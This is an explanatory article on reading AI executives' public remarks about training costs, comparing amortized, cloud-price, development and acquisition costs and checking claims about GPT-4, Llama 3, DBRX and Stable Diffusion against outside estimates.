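# AI company executives' public statements about training costs as evidence

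## What a training cost figure can count

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on training a model. Much of what the public knows comes from their executives' remarks in interviews and at public events, and from outside researchers' estimates. The main speakers are OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, xAI founder Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

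A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into a working model. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from text, images or audio. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model through further rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars for data, specialised labour and computation combined.

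Precise training costs are hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders would need such details to estimate a cost with any confidence, and without them a spoken remark often becomes the accepted figure. Meyer's Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024) states that the companies do not disclose precise costs, then relies on Altman's statement that GPT-4 had cost "more than" $100 million and on forecasts by Amodei.

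In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues compared their cost trend with Amodei's statement that a single training run would cost close to a billion dollars in 2024. They had to infer what kind of cost he meant, and assumed it was amortized. That reading is reasonable, but a different one would have changed the comparison a great deal.

### One model, five costs

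A hypothetical company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, including post-training. Each chip costs $30,000 with its share of servers and networking, and loses 28% of that price in a year, close to the rate that Cottier and colleagues use. Renting such a chip would cost $2 an hour, which is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, used a range of $1.50 to $3 for Nvidia's H100 chip when it estimated OpenAI's spending in 2024.

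The simplest figure is the acquisition cost, the purchase price of the whole cluster the company trained the model on. Here it is $300 million. Journalists and executives can easily end up using this figure because a company that has just bought a cluster knows exactly what it paid.

But the company still has the chips when the run ends, so amortized cost counts only the share of their value that the run uses up, usually plus electricity. Over 90 days, about a quarter of a year, the chips lose about 7% of their price, or $20.7 million. If each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $1.7 million, for a total of $22.4 million.

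A third method values the computing time at its market price, regardless of what the company paid. The unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours, and at $2 each the cloud-price cost is $43.2 million. That is nearly double the amortized figure, which is about the average gap Cottier and colleagues found across real models.

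All of these figures cover the cost of the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, but not the earlier experiments and failed attempts. Development cost includes those as well, along with evaluation and research staff. If experiments and failed attempts take as many chip-hours as the final run, and 100 researchers work on the model for a year at $330,000 each, the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, then the computing costs $86.4 million at rental prices and the development cost is $119.4 million. With amortized prices for the computing, the development cost would be about $78 million, so even a speaker who specifies "development cost" leaves the figure somewhat ambiguous.

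The last quantity is research compute, which is all the computation a company uses to develop models, across all its models, as opposed to serving customers. If the invented company keeps its cluster busy with research all year, 180 days on this model and the rest on others, its research compute for the year costs $175.2 million at rental prices.

| Quantity | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
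| Amortized cost | Value the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity | $22 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours of the final run at the market rent | $43 million |
| Development cost | Final run, experiments, failed runs, evaluation and staff, with computing at the market rent | $119 million |
| Yearly research compute | All computing for model development in a year, at the market rent | $175 million |
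| Acquisition cost | Purchase price of the whole cluster | $300 million |

The company's chief executive could give any of these answers in good faith, though the largest is more than 13 times the smallest. The spread can be wider for real models. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $40 million for the final run and an acquisition cost of $800 million, 20 times as much. Across their sample, the acquisition cost was one to two orders of magnitude higher.

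The invented yearly total is probably low as well. In the example, the final run takes a quarter of the year's R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of all released models, including post-training, took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3%. At OpenAI's proportion, a company with a single $43 million final run would spend about $450 million on R&D compute.

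Which of the five costs to use depends on the question. Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the economics of training over time, and acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer needs. Development cost measures what a company must spend to arrive at a new model, because it includes the experiments needed to find out what works, though a rival that can copy the method may spend much less.

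### What the figure may leave out

Even when it is clear which of the five quantities a speaker means, it can be unclear what that quantity includes. Post-training is the most difficult case, because even careful researchers classify it differently. In work published through Epoch AI, Denain and Wu include it in the final training run, while Cottier and colleagues count fine-tuning, a form of post-training, with the experiments. The amount of computation involved varies by model. For OpenAI's "o-series" of reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took anywhere from 1% to 30% of the computation used to train the underlying model.

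A training cost figure also depends on where one model ends and the next begins. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI had built the o-series on top of GPT-4o and its smaller version. If so, the cost of an o-series model could cover only the added training, or it could also include the cost of its base model. A figure for a whole model family might also include smaller versions and later updates. Adding up separate figures for each member can count the same base model several times.

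A figure for computing leaves out staff, which are a large cost. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, or roughly a fifth to a third if the value of shares granted to employees is excluded. The study doesn't count the cost of buying training data or of the data-centre building, both of which may be substantial.

Failed runs and experiments are harder to attribute to a single model, since the lessons from one experiment may serve several. Cottier and colleagues put the total computation for a model's development at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The invented company's total is twice that of its final run, well within this range. If it were four times, the company's computing bill at rental prices would be $173 million instead of $86 million.

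Some of the relevant spending may not look like part of the project. In distillation, for example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, "teacher" model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that regulators should count the training of the teacher and discarded work, because a developer that wants a model to look cheap could otherwise leave out much of what went into it. But their definition of development excludes human labour and the purchase of hardware, so a developer could follow their standard fully and still report far less than its full development cost.

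A training cost figure also depends on whose cost it counts. Google designs its own AI chips and does not sell them, so they have no purchase price, and it pays less for them than it would for a competitor's. Market rent overstates what such a company spends. In 2024, OpenAI owned little hardware and rented from Microsoft, so the rent was a real expense for OpenAI, while Microsoft paid to acquire the hardware.

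Lastly, the word "training" can be misleading when it refers to a company's budget. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending on training compute at $3 billion and listed research compute separately. Epoch AI could not tell how OpenAI divided the two, so it combined them into a total of about $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs of released models cost only about $500 million. Epoch AI also cites a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. This is likewise a total for the year, not the cost of any one model.

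### A definition in law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included a precise definition of training cost. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer, here including whole-number ones) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The developer would estimate the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

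This is a cloud-price cost, and the wording settles several of the ambiguities above. A company that owns its chips and a company that rents them at a discount would both use the average market price. A later fall in rental prices would not change the figure, because it uses the price at the start of training. The dollar test covers only computing power, so it excludes staff, data and buildings. The drafters wrote a separate test for fine-tuning a covered model, which had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2026 the state would have adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation each year.

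Under this rule, the hypothetical run costs $43.2 million, well below the threshold, even though the company paid $300 million for the cluster.

The bill did not specify whether the computing power used to train a model included experiments and failed runs, or how to treat a developer's own post-training before release. These omissions can affect whether a model meets the bill's cost threshold. If the rent were $2.50 an hour, the invented company's final run would cost $54 million, which is below the threshold, but the run and the experiments together would cost $108 million, which is above it.

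Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it targeted only large and expensive models and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which dropped the dollar test. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

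### Questions to put to a statement

An executive on a podcast has no statutory definition to follow, and interviewers seldom ask for one. The listener has to supply the questions:

- Which model does the figure describe? It may be one released version, a family, or a "next generation" that has no name yet. If the model builds on an earlier one, the figure may or may not include the earlier training.
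- Which quantity is it? If the speaker gives no hint, all five remain possible. It also matters whether post-training and staff are in the figure, and whether the number is exact. "More than $100 million" sets a floor and no ceiling.
- Had the run finished? After a run, the company has invoices and usage records. Before it, there is only a budget or a hope, and plans for chips and computing change.
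- Does the speaker know at first hand? A chief executive can look up the company's own bills, though a figure from memory may still be wrong. A remark about what "the industry" or a competitor spends may be no more than an informed guess, because rivals keep their costs from each other as well as from the public.

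## How outsiders estimate the cost of a training run

An outsider who wants to check an executive's figure needs to know how many chip-hours the run took and what a chip-hour cost. The most thorough public attempt to estimate both is the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University.

### Chip prices, depreciation and electricity

The team began with Epoch AI's database of notable AI models, which then had 796 entries. They kept the 276 models that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had a training compute estimate. For each, they recorded the chip type, chip count, training time and utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves), where the developer had published them. The main results cover 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. A second dataset holds historical prices for 24 kinds of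 chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

Putting a chip to work costs more than its sale price, because the chip also needs a server and a network. The team compared the prices of single Nvidia chips with those of complete eight-chip servers and found that the server multiplies the cost per chip by about 1.64. Networking between servers adds another 23% to that. An Nvidia A100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020, therefore costs a little over $30,000 as part of a working cluster.

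Next comes depreciation. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so:

value at start of run = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

After one year a chip keeps 72% of its value, and after two years about 52%. Outsiders can often estimate total chip-hours even when they know neither the number of chips nor the length of the run, so the team estimated the value lost during the run with a straight-line approximation that needs only chip-hours:

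amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. The approximation gives a loss of 32% for a year-long run, while the exact formula gives 28%. The difference is small for a run of a few months.

Under this method, a company that trains on two-year-old chips has about half the hardware cost per chip-hour of one that trains on new chips of the same type, even if both paid the same price for them. The assumed rate of depreciation has only a modest effect on the estimates. Lowering it from 0.14 to 0.10 reduced them by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Faster depreciation lowers the value of the chips at the start of the run but raises the share of that value that the run uses up, and the two effects partly cancel.

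To estimate electricity costs, the team multiplied the hardware's rated power by the share it draws in practice, which they put at 75% for Nvidia's chips and 43% for Google's. They added 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution, then multiplied by the chip-hours and the average industrial electricity price. Energy averaged 9% of the amortized cost, so even a large error in the electricity estimate would have little effect on the total.

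### Rental prices, experiments and staff

The cloud-price method requires choosing a rental rate. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the provider its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and looked for the price closest in time. They used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for runs that lasted weeks, because the quotes they received from cloud companies could be substantially lower than public prices. The three-year rate seemed the closest substitute for those quotes.

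Both methods showed costs growing at nearly the same pace, by a factor of 2.4 a year with amortized costs and 2.5 with rental prices. The team therefore trusts rental prices for estimating the trend, but much less for estimating the cost of a single model whose developer owns its chips or has a private deal.

For the development cost, the team's range of 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run, with a median of 2.2, rests on a few older cases:

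- OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which used at least 14% as much computation as the main run. The true overhead was almost certainly higher.
- BigScience, the research collaboration behind the open model BLOOM, spent about 63% of its compute on smaller models.
- Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3, at "roughly 2x higher" than its largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one published estimate put experimentation at half the amount of training.

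The upper limit of 4 is based on a judgement that several large experiments might precede a run. It now looks low, at least for a company's whole research effort. The shares that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply R&D compute spending of roughly 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs. That spending includes basic research and models the companies never released, so these ratios can't simply replace the 2024 factor. The ratios are also in dollars, and would be smaller in FLOP because experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do.

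The staff estimate starts from the list of contributors in a model's technical report. For most models, Cottier and colleagues assumed each contributor spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the model, with a median of 20%. They multiplied this fraction by the number of contributors, typical pay and the length of the project. They warn that the pay figures may be unreliable for a young company because its shares are hard to value.

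### The GPT-4 estimate, rebuilt

OpenAI did not publish how many chips it used to train GPT-4 or for how long, but readers can roughly retrace how Cottier and colleagues got from $800 million of hardware to an amortized cost of $40 million, including energy.

If the chips were A100s at a little over $30,000 each, $800 million would buy about 26,000 of them. Nvidia released the A100 in May 2020, and the method allows 90 days for delivery. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the run took three months, the chips were 21 months old when it started and had kept 57% of their value, or $455 million. Depreciation during the run comes to $37 million. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds roughly $3 million, for a total of $40 million. The chip type and run length are assumptions, and other combinations could produce the same total.

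The rental figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which puts the training cost of GPT-4 at $78,352,034. Divided by the 57 million chip-hours in the reconstruction, that is a bit less than $1.40 an hour. The eight digits come from the arithmetic, and "about $80 million" would have been a fairer indication of the estimate's precision. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the figure as $79 million.

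Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's entire development at $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. The GPT-4 figure is close to the cost of the final run multiplied by the median factor of 2.2. Staff costs are additional. OpenAI's technical report lists 284 contributors, which under the median assumptions is equivalent to 57 full-time workers costing about $19 million a year. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost for the four models the team studied in detail. If GPT-4 was within that range, its total development cost was between about $140 million and $190 million.

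### Gemini Ultra and the cost of Google's chips

The choice of method matters far more than usual for Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the family that Google announced in late 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated an amortized cost of $30 million, while Stanford HAI's cloud-price estimate was $191.4 million, more than six times as high. The average gap between the two methods was about twofold.

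The main difficulty is that Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), have no known purchase price, so the team made two guesses. For the low one, it scaled the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100 down to a TPU's performance, leaving out Google's design costs, its smaller production volumes and the expense of working with its partner Broadcom. The high one is the price an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have sold for, including Nvidia's markup. For the fourth-generation TPU, the guesses were $2,203 and $12,119, and the team used their geometric mean, $5,176. Using only the high guess would make the hardware cost of a model trained on these chips 2.3 times as large, and using only the low guess would make it less than half as large.

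Rental prices, however, include whatever margin Google charges its customers. The $191 million is best read as what an outside customer might have paid to repeat the run, while the $30 million is an estimate of Google's own cost. GPT-4 was the more expensive of the two models by amortized cost, but Gemini Ultra cost well over twice as much as GPT-4 by cloud price.

The staff estimate for Gemini Ultra is also uncertain. Google named 941 contributors, and the team assumed that the 428 in the most general category each gave about 1% of their time. Even so, staff made up 49% of the development cost, the highest share of the four models, which the team suspects is too high.

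### Missing information and margins of error

The formulas are only as accurate as the chip-hours entered into them. When Cottier and colleagues needed a training start date or a rental price but did not know how long the run had lasted, they assumed about 33 days, the median of the known cases. They did not count interest on hardware loans, and they had no access to private contracts, including the one setting what OpenAI paid Microsoft for computing. Stanford HAI reported that only 48 of the 138 large models that qualified for its cost analysis had enough information for an estimate. The sample therefore favours developers who disclose more.

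Cottier and colleagues ran simulations to see how far off a typical estimate might be. They expected estimates of acquisition costs to be accurate within a factor of two for Nvidia-type chips and about four for TPUs. Estimates of amortized costs were less certain, mainly because the number of chip-hours was uncertain.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, acquisition cost | $800 million | $400 million to $1.6 billion |
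| GPT-4, amortized cost | $40 million | $12 million to $160 million |
| Gemini Ultra, amortized cost | $30 million | $6 million to $150 million |

Even this may be optimistic for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, the compute figure for GPT-4 comes from secondhand reporting on the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI therefore labels it "Speculative", the loosest of three grades, with a 90% range of about 31 times in either direction. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, size and training data, so the error on compute alone could be smaller.

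One way to estimate training compute when the hardware is unknown is to count the arithmetic operations. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has published the architecture and the amount of data, because it avoids guessing what share of the hardware's peak speed the run achieved, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

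The other method is to infer compute from test scores. For each test, researchers fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off the amount that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. This method overestimates compute when a developer has found a more efficient way to train. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency.

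### Two checks against real bills

An appendix to the study by Cottier and colleagues compares its estimates with actual costs. The team found only two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, for which they knew the computing resources and the cost independently.

BigScience used 1.16 million A100-hours to train BLOOM and reported a cost of $3 million, including experiments. The final run accounted for about 37% of the project's energy use, which suggests that run cost about $1.2 million. The cloud-price method gave $1.99 million, about two-thirds above that figure, and the amortized method gave $0.8 million, a third below it.

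For OPT-175B, Meta's training log records 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate was 25% below that figure, and the amortized estimate was 65% below it. The comparison may overstate the amortized method's error, because the hourly rate for a cluster could include more than depreciation and electricity.

Errors of this size are tolerable when no other figure is available. But the comparison tested only the conversion from chip-hours to dollars, because both developers had published the chips and hours they used. GPT-4's chip-hours are uncertain, and nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run the same check on its estimated cost, which is more than 20 times that of either model.

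### Estimates since 2024

The 2024 study covers models only through 2023, so it is now best treated as a starting point. Stanford HAI added estimates based on cloud prices of $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2, and noted that Llama was one of the few 2024 models whose cost could be estimated. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report has no section on training costs.

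Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that the chips rented for $1.50 to $3 per hour each. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives roughly $390 million. Using all the low ends gives $130 million and using all the high ends gives almost $1.2 billion, though the three estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

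Where the evidence is a count of operations rather than chips, Denain and Wu convert it with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and the same $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on chips as fast as the H100 would then cost $12 million to $56 million, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about the FLOP count. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, so the same number of operations costs more there. A single rate for converting FLOP to dollars therefore becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning makes up more of a model's training.

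Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity, and got the same answer both times. This agreement supports the estimated price of a chip-hour but not the number of hours, because both calculations use the same 246 million figure.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, compared with 2.4 times in the 2024 study. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023, slightly faster than the 0.14 that the study used for depreciation. Judging by the study's sensitivity test, using the newer rate would change an amortized cost by less than 10%.

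The faster cost trend is harder to reconcile with the individual estimates. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, growth of 2.4 times a year would give about $740 million by July 2026, and growth of 3.5 times about $2.6 billion. But in *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to that month and finds only a tenfold rise since GPT-4, to about $400 million. The most expensive recent runs may be missing because nobody has enough information to estimate their cost. The cost of single runs may also have grown more slowly than the trend. Anthropic says that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

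### Executives' remarks inside the estimates

An outside estimate can be used to check a company's statement only if the estimate does not depend on that statement or on something else the company said. In practice, outside estimates often do depend on what the company has said.

The outside estimates are also less independent than they look. Cottier and Rahman led the cost research for Stanford HAI's 2024 report, and the cloud prices in their study first appeared in that report. A journalist who cites "Stanford" for $78 million and "Epoch" for $40 million is citing one group of researchers who priced the same run in two ways.

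Grok 4 is the clearest case of an outside estimate that relies on a company's own statements. Epoch AI says its figures for chip-hours and FLOP rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". If Musk named a cost for Grok 4 close to the $490 million estimate, that would show that xAI's statements about chips and dollars are consistent with each other, but not that either is true. The spending total that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI in 2024 has a similar weakness, because it traces back to documents that investors received and journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of that year.

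Outsiders also cite executives' remarks for comparison with their own estimates. Stanford HAI opened its 2024 discussion of training costs with Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million, then gave its own estimate of $78 million without explaining the difference. Cottier and colleagues suggest that runs could pass a billion dollars sooner than their trend implies, and cite "news reporting on training costs" in support. That reporting is the New York Times interview in which Amodei made his billion-dollar remark. A reader could easily mistake the study's suggestion for independent support for Amodei's remark, and so count the remark twice.

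The estimate of GPT-4's cost is more independent of executives' statements. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) say in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the study, that their hardware and duration figures come from developers' disclosures or "credible third-party reporting". None of their formulas uses Altman's dollar figure as an input. The reports on GPT-4's hardware may ultimately come from people at OpenAI or Microsoft, so the estimate isn't fully independent, but someone who leaks a chip count is at least a different source from a chief executive who states a price on stage.

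## Executives on models already released: GPT-4, Llama and others

Outsiders can most easily test remarks about a finished model from the speaker's own company. In the most quoted remark of this kind, however, the speaker did not give a figure himself.

### Altman on GPT-4

Altman spoke at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 13, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023), a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. People were speculating that the model had cost $100 million to train, which OpenAI had not confirmed. When asked about this, Altman said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to Kundu's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Wired also reported the exchange, and Stanford HAI was still citing the Wired article two years later.

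The $100 million figure and its description as a "training" cost both came from the rumour. Altman added only that the true figure was higher. He didn't say how much higher, whether it covered the final run or the whole project, whether it included staff, or whether it reflected what OpenAI paid to rent the hardware or what Microsoft spent on it.

His reply is true of some of the outside estimates for GPT-4 and false of others:

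| Quantity | Outside estimate | More than $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | $40 million | No |
| Cloud-price cost of the final run | $79 million | No |
| Amortized hardware cost of the whole development | $90 million | No, but close |
| Development cost, including staff | about $140 million to $190 million | Yes |
| Acquisition cost of the cluster | $800 million | Yes |

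Altman's statement most naturally fits development cost. Cottier and colleagues write in their conclusion that total development costs at the frontier are "already over $100 million", which agrees with him. If he meant the amortized cost of the final run and was right, their estimate of that cost is less than 40% of the true figure. This is possible, since their 90% range extends to $160 million. If the errors are roughly log-normal, as they mostly assume, the chance that the amortized cost exceeded $100 million is about one in seven.

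The cloud-price figure is harder to rule out. The run used roughly 57 million chip-hours, which would have cost $100 million at $1.75 per chip-hour instead of just under $1.40. OpenAI's actual rate is not public, so Altman could have been right even if he meant only the rent for the final run.

Altman's remark sets only a minimum of $100 million, so it would be equally true if the total were $101 million or $800 million. It can count against an estimate below $100 million but can't confirm a higher one. Someone who had spent $800 million would probably not answer a question about $100 million that way in ordinary conversation, which suggests a total in the low hundreds of millions. But that is a guess about how people talk, and Altman had good reason to be vague.

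The "more than" in Altman's answer is easily lost in repetition. Five days after the event, Fortune (2023) wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million", though this may have been the old rumour rather than his answer. The Economist's *Meet the French start up hoping to take on OpenAI* later mentioned the $100 million that OpenAI "apparently spent" to develop the model, giving an exact sum and applying it to development rather than training. Meyer, writing in Fortune in 2024, kept the "more than" and called the figure vague. The wording matters when someone compares the remark with an estimate. Stanford HAI's $79 million looks roughly consistent with a flat $100 million, but if the cost was more than $100 million, the estimate is either too low or measures something else.

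### Zuckerberg on Llama 3

Meta published much more about Llama 3 than OpenAI did about GPT-4. Outsiders know the chip-hours, and the main uncertainty is the price.

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a set of three models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg said in an interview that the Llama 3 models had cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" in computing power to train, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Aims to Rival OpenAI, Google With New Llama AI Model* (2024), published the same day. He expected future models to take "many billions of dollars of compute".

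The article quotes only the sum directly. The plural "models" and the limit to computing power come from the reporter's paraphrase, and the article's opening applies the same sum to Llama 3.1 alone. "Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million and, unlike Altman's phrase, also implies an upper limit, because hardly anyone would use it for $1 billion or more.

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, the data sheet that accompanies the model, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B version and 39.3 million for all three versions combined. These numbers are plausible. NVIDIA says Meta trained the largest version on more than 16,000 H100s, and 16,000 chips would accumulate 30.84 million hours in about 80 days, close to the training time of about 90 days that Stanford HAI gives.

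The operation count supports the same conclusion. Meta put the 405B model's training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with utilization of about 40% in the main phase. At that rate, training would take 26.7 million H100-hours, which leaves about 4 million for less efficient phases, interruptions and perhaps post-training. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a "relatively simple" post-training procedure that avoided more complex reinforcement learning, so post-training is unlikely to have added much.

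At $2 an hour, the 405B model cost $62 million and the whole family $79 million. The lowest sum consistent with Zuckerberg's statement is 2.5 times the family's cost. He may also have been counting the two smaller Llama 3 models that Meta had released in April. If those took as many hours as the small models in the July release, the total would still be only $96 million.

The simplest way to close the gap is to assume a higher rental price. Stanford HAI estimated $170 million for the 405B model alone, which implies about $5.50 per chip-hour by Meta's own count of chip-hours. At that price all three models would have cost $217 million, and "hundreds of millions" would be just about true. H100s were in high demand in early 2024, so $2 may be too low. But Meta trained on its own cluster, so it paid neither price. Using amortized cost widens the gap. If a chip with its share of the cluster cost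 $30,000 and was a year old when training began, the three models used up about $34 million of hardware and electricity.

Experiments and failed runs could also account for the difference. With the median factor of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues, computing for the whole development costs $173 million at $2 an hour. A factor of 2.5, well within their range, would bring it to about $200 million.

Zuckerberg may instead have meant the cost of the cluster. Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each and said it used this design to train Llama 3. At $30,000 per chip, one such cluster cost $720 million, and the 16,000 or so chips that trained the 405B model cost about $490 million. Either sum fits his words, but both are poor measures of what Llama cost because Meta bought the chips for other purposes too. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he bought H100s because Reels,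 Meta's short-video service, had needed more GPUs than the company had, and he wanted spare capacity for things Meta could not yet foresee.

The figure seems most likely to cover computing for the whole development. This reading is closest to the reported wording and requires only an ordinary amount of experimentation and a rental price slightly above $2 per chip-hour. The chip-hours rule out the reading that the figure covers only the final runs at $2 an hour, but even a precise count can't settle the question when we don't know what the speaker was including.

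### Databricks on DBRX

Smaller companies have given more exact figures, and DBRX is the most instructive case because its developer later revised the figure. Databricks, which sells data-management software, released this open language model in March 2024. Naveen Rao, its vice-president of generative AI, told TechCrunch that the company had spent $10 million and two months on training, according to MSPoweruser's *Databricks' $10 million-worth new DBRX open-source language models are finally here*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the same cost and duration, and said the company used 3,000 H100 chips.

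Running 3,000 chips for 60 days takes 4.3 million chip-hours, which would cost $8.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Rao's figure implies $2.31 per chip-hour, an ordinary price, so anyone who checked the claim in 2024 would have found it plausible.

Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi later said the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster, of which only $4 million went to the run that produced DBRX, as Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi* reports. The other $16 million or so went on downtime, false starts and the mistakes of an inexperienced team. The original $10 million figure was therefore 2.5 times the cost of the final run and half the cost of the cluster.

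At $2 per chip-hour, $4 million pays for 28 days on 3,000 chips and $20 million for 139 days, so neither sum matches two months. The $10 million may have covered the final stretch of work, including some failed attempts, but Databricks hasn't explained how it arrived at the figure.

Counting operations doesn't settle the matter either. Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 36 billion of its 132 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $4.2 million with 35% utilization, close to Ghodsi's figure, or $9.7 million with 15% utilization, close to Rao's. Denain and Wu treat both utilization rates as plausible for pre-training.

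Ghodsi's version deserves more trust because he separated the final run from the rest and admitted to waste, which executives rarely invent. However, his numbers are round, and he gave them well after the event.

The 2024 check succeeded because Databricks had disclosed the cost, the number of chips and the duration. As with Grok 4, the company's figures were consistent with one another, but they did not show how much of the two months was spent on the released model.

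Ghodsi's figures also put total computing at five times the final run, a ratio that is rarely available. Cottier and colleagues assumed it was at most four. A team training its first model of this size probably wastes more computing than OpenAI or Meta would, so the ratio may not apply to them.

### Stability AI and Mistral

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, disclosed the hardware and hours behind his cost figure for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the team had trained it on 256 A100 chips. The run took about 150,000 hours, worth about $600,000 at market price, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. These must be chip-hours, since 150,000 hours of elapsed time would be 17 years. With 256 chips, the run would have taken about 24 days.

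Mostaque's figure of $600,000 is a cloud-price cost at $4 per chip-hour, a high rate. Clark (2023), in issue 328 of his AI research newsletter *Import AI*, also cites Mostaque's tweets but puts the original price at around $300,000, which would be $2 an hour for the same run. Perhaps $600,000 was the list price and $300,000 was closer to what Stability AI paid, though neither Mostaque nor Clark says so. At $1.40 an hour, roughly the rate used in Stanford HAI's GPT-4 estimate, the run would cost $210,000.

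The choice of hourly rental price can therefore change a cloud-price figure almost threefold, even when the speaker has stated the method and the hours. For GPT-4, 57 million A100-hours at Mostaque's $4 an hour would cost $228 million, and Altman's remark would be true of the final run alone.

Repeating a training run can cost less than the original did. Clark reports that the startup Mosaic worked out how to train a comparable image model for $160,000 a few months after the original, and later for less than $50,000. Mosaic had found cheaper methods, so its costs don't show that the earlier figures were wrong.

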